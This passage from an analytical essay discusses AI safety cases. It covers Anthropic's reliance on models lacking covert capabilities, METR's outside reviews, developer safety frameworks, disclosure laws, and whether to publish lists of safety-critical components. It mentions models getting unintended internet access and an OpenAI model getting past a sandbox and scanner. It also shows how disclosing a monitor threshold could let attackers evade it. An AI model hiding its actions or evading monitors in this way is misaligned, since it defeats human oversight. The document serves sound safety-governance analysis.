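Anthropic sometimes stops counting a component towards its safety argument. In 2025 it described offline monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks in past conversations, as one of its biological safeguards. In February it reported that it had given this monitoring less priority because the results were rarely useful enough to act on. Recording such a change lets a reviewer ask whether the rest of the argument still holds without the component.

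### A premise that both pillars share

In the April update, Anthropic reorganised its argument around what it called two pillars. For a model to cause harm, it has to attempt something harmful, and the attempt has to succeed despite the company's protections. The structure is the same as the coding agent's:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

The formula is correct if the second number applies to the attempts that would actually occur. But both estimates depend on the model being bad at hiding what it does. If that is wrong, the audit may have missed a dangerous goal and the monitor may miss the resulting actions.

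Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, if the premise holds, the chance of an attempt is 0.01 and the chance of success is 0.1, which multiply to 0.001. If the premise is false, suppose both are 0.5, which gives 0.25. An assessor who is 98% sure of the premise should then estimate the risk as

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.25 ≈ 0.006

That is six times the original figure, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 2% chance that the premise is false. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would gain more from testing whether models can hide their actions than from improving a monitor that already works well against models that can't hide them.

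By August, Anthropic had made this premise, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the first of the eight claims in its argument. Anthropic also acknowledged in its August report that many of the other claims would fail without it, according to a commentary by thezvi. The claims again give monitoring limited credit. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the company could prevent a catastrophe if a model had an unknown and widespread tendency to cause serious harm.

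Anthropic's grounds for confidence weakened during 2026. In April it gave less weight to its record with previous models, because Mythos Preview was a larger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones. It judged the risk to be very low but higher than before. In August it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

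That was a reasonable use of the incidents, since an argument can look sound and still rest on a false premise. In his commentary, thezvi makes the same point more sharply. Anthropic expected to notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, but models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also disputes that the eight routes are enough. A developer that prepares only for the dangers it has listed learns little about how it would cope with one it missed.

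### Who has checked

The main outside reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a version with five passages that the public did not see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the corresponding part of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but did neither. A review of this kind can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot establish that a monitor runs where the developer thinks it does.

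METR had much more access for its review of the section on automated research, which concerns the danger that AI could make AI development too fast to control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk as of July 15. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which cast doubt on whether the company's own alarm had worked.

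Readers cannot fully judge that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material.

Other checks are less independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, can request an external review of a risk report, but had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also had a Claude model review the draft, with access to internal messages and code. In 24 minutes the model produced several criticisms, including that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published them. The review evidently found real problems,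 but a Claude model assessing Anthropic's case for trusting Claude models cannot replace an outside reviewer.

### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have written policies for deciding when a model is safe enough to deploy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a safeguards report when a model reaches a high level of dangerous capability, and an internal advisory group reviews the report. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review when a model reaches a critical capability level, both before external launch and before some large internal deployments. Both frameworks can lead a developer to name its protections before deployment, but this work starts once there is a model to measure, because the model's measured capabilities trigger it.

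OpenAI's accounts of its own operations are more concrete than a framework because they name particular components. These include its internal monitor, a sandbox, and a scanner, though OpenAI's account of the last two came after a model had got past them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

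| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice from any developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as choosing and checking protections | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The low scores for risk analysis are the most relevant here because that part covers how much risk a developer tolerates and how well its protections must work. Stelling and colleagues wanted each developer to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the protections it would then require. For the coding agent, the sign could be 20 hazardous attempts a year, and the standard could be a monitor and shutdown that fail on at most one in ten. Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying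 how to measure them.

Developers also tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance, which is the opposite of designating components during preliminary design. Outsiders therefore have little to assess until a model already needs the protections.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a written commitment existed, so their scores do not show whether the developer keeps it or whether its unwritten practice is better. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy and its risk reports. A developer with modest written commitments and excellent monitors would score badly even though it might be safe, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

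### What outside rules require

Several laws and agreements now ask developers to explain their safety measures.

| Rule | What it asks of large developers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A framework that meets set criteria for managing risk | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A framework, which must also cover internal use; reports of serious incidents | The public, for the framework |
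| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public, for the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The auditors |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Outside auditors or evaluators; minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027 | The auditors |

A developer could probably satisfy the duties in force without recording which components its safety conclusion depends on. It could describe its monitoring and report its incidents without saying whether its safety argument would still hold if the monitoring failed. These duties also don't require the description at an early stage of design, whereas the NRC did for the mixed-oxide plant.

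The EU code comes closest to asking for designation. Developers can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Besides the framework, the code calls for a report on each model before it goes on the market. The report must describe the safety measures, their limitations and the foreseeable conditions in which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A developer that wrote this report carefully would have done much of the work of designating safety-critical components, though only shortly before release. The audits in Illinois and the control standards under the White House accord could go further, since an auditor has to know which of a company's controls matter in order to test them. The accord's standards are not due until next month, so they may still call for a list of those controls.

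California's law may also discourage developers from making precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise of "appropriate" monitoring is much harder to break than a promise of a monitor with 99% coverage. A legal duty to name components would need to let developers revise the list openly, or lawyers will advise against putting anything definite on it.

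### Changing designs and secrecy

Developers have two serious objections to publishing a list of relied-on components. One is that a list of exact parts would soon be wrong, because a company may alter a prompt, a filter or a monitoring threshold every week. Anthropic, for example, changed its biological classifiers repeatedly in the nine months before its February report, to strengthen them and reduce their cost.

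This is a good argument against fixing every detail early, but it does not apply to the components' functions. Through all those changes, the classifiers still had to block help with biological weapons. A company that changes the functions themselves every week has no settled safety argument to protect. The list can specify each component, its function and its minimum performance, while engineers record the version separately and update that record with each release. Anthropic already does part of this by running a dedicated round of adversarial testing before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers.

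The other objection is that a list of safety-critical components would tell attackers which parts to defeat. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It left a section on biological safeguards out of the public February report for public safety reasons.

The strength of this objection depends on how much detail the developer publishes. An attacker learns almost nothing if the coding-agent company announces that a permission layer refuses deletions, but learns to change 100 records at a time if the company announces that the monitor examines only tasks that change more than 100. Anthropic's reports suggest that a developer can publish a good deal before giving attackers that kind of help. In February it named its main monitoring measures, gave a sampling rate,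 and stated that the monitors missed some internal uses and all outside ones.

A developer can show assessors the remaining details in a confidential list. The NRC's review of the mixed-oxide plant shows how closely an assessor can examine such a list. AI developers have begun to allow similar scrutiny. Anthropic now gives a METR team access like an employee's, and says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company does.

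A weakness of confidential review is that the public has to trust the assessor, so the terms of access matter. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Assessors also need the right to say when a developer has removed something important, a right METR used in November. They should not need the developer's permission to publish an unfavourable conclusion. Under the older terms of the misalignment review, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether.

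The assessor should receive the list early and keep each dated version. A developer who writes the list after testing can easily credit whatever happened to work. If the coding-agent company's list from preliminary design allows the monitor and shutdown to fail on one demand in 10, and tests later show that they fail on one in five, the assessor can see that the company has missed its own limit. The company cannot quietly change the limit, so it has to improve the monitor, strengthen the permission layer or accept more risk.
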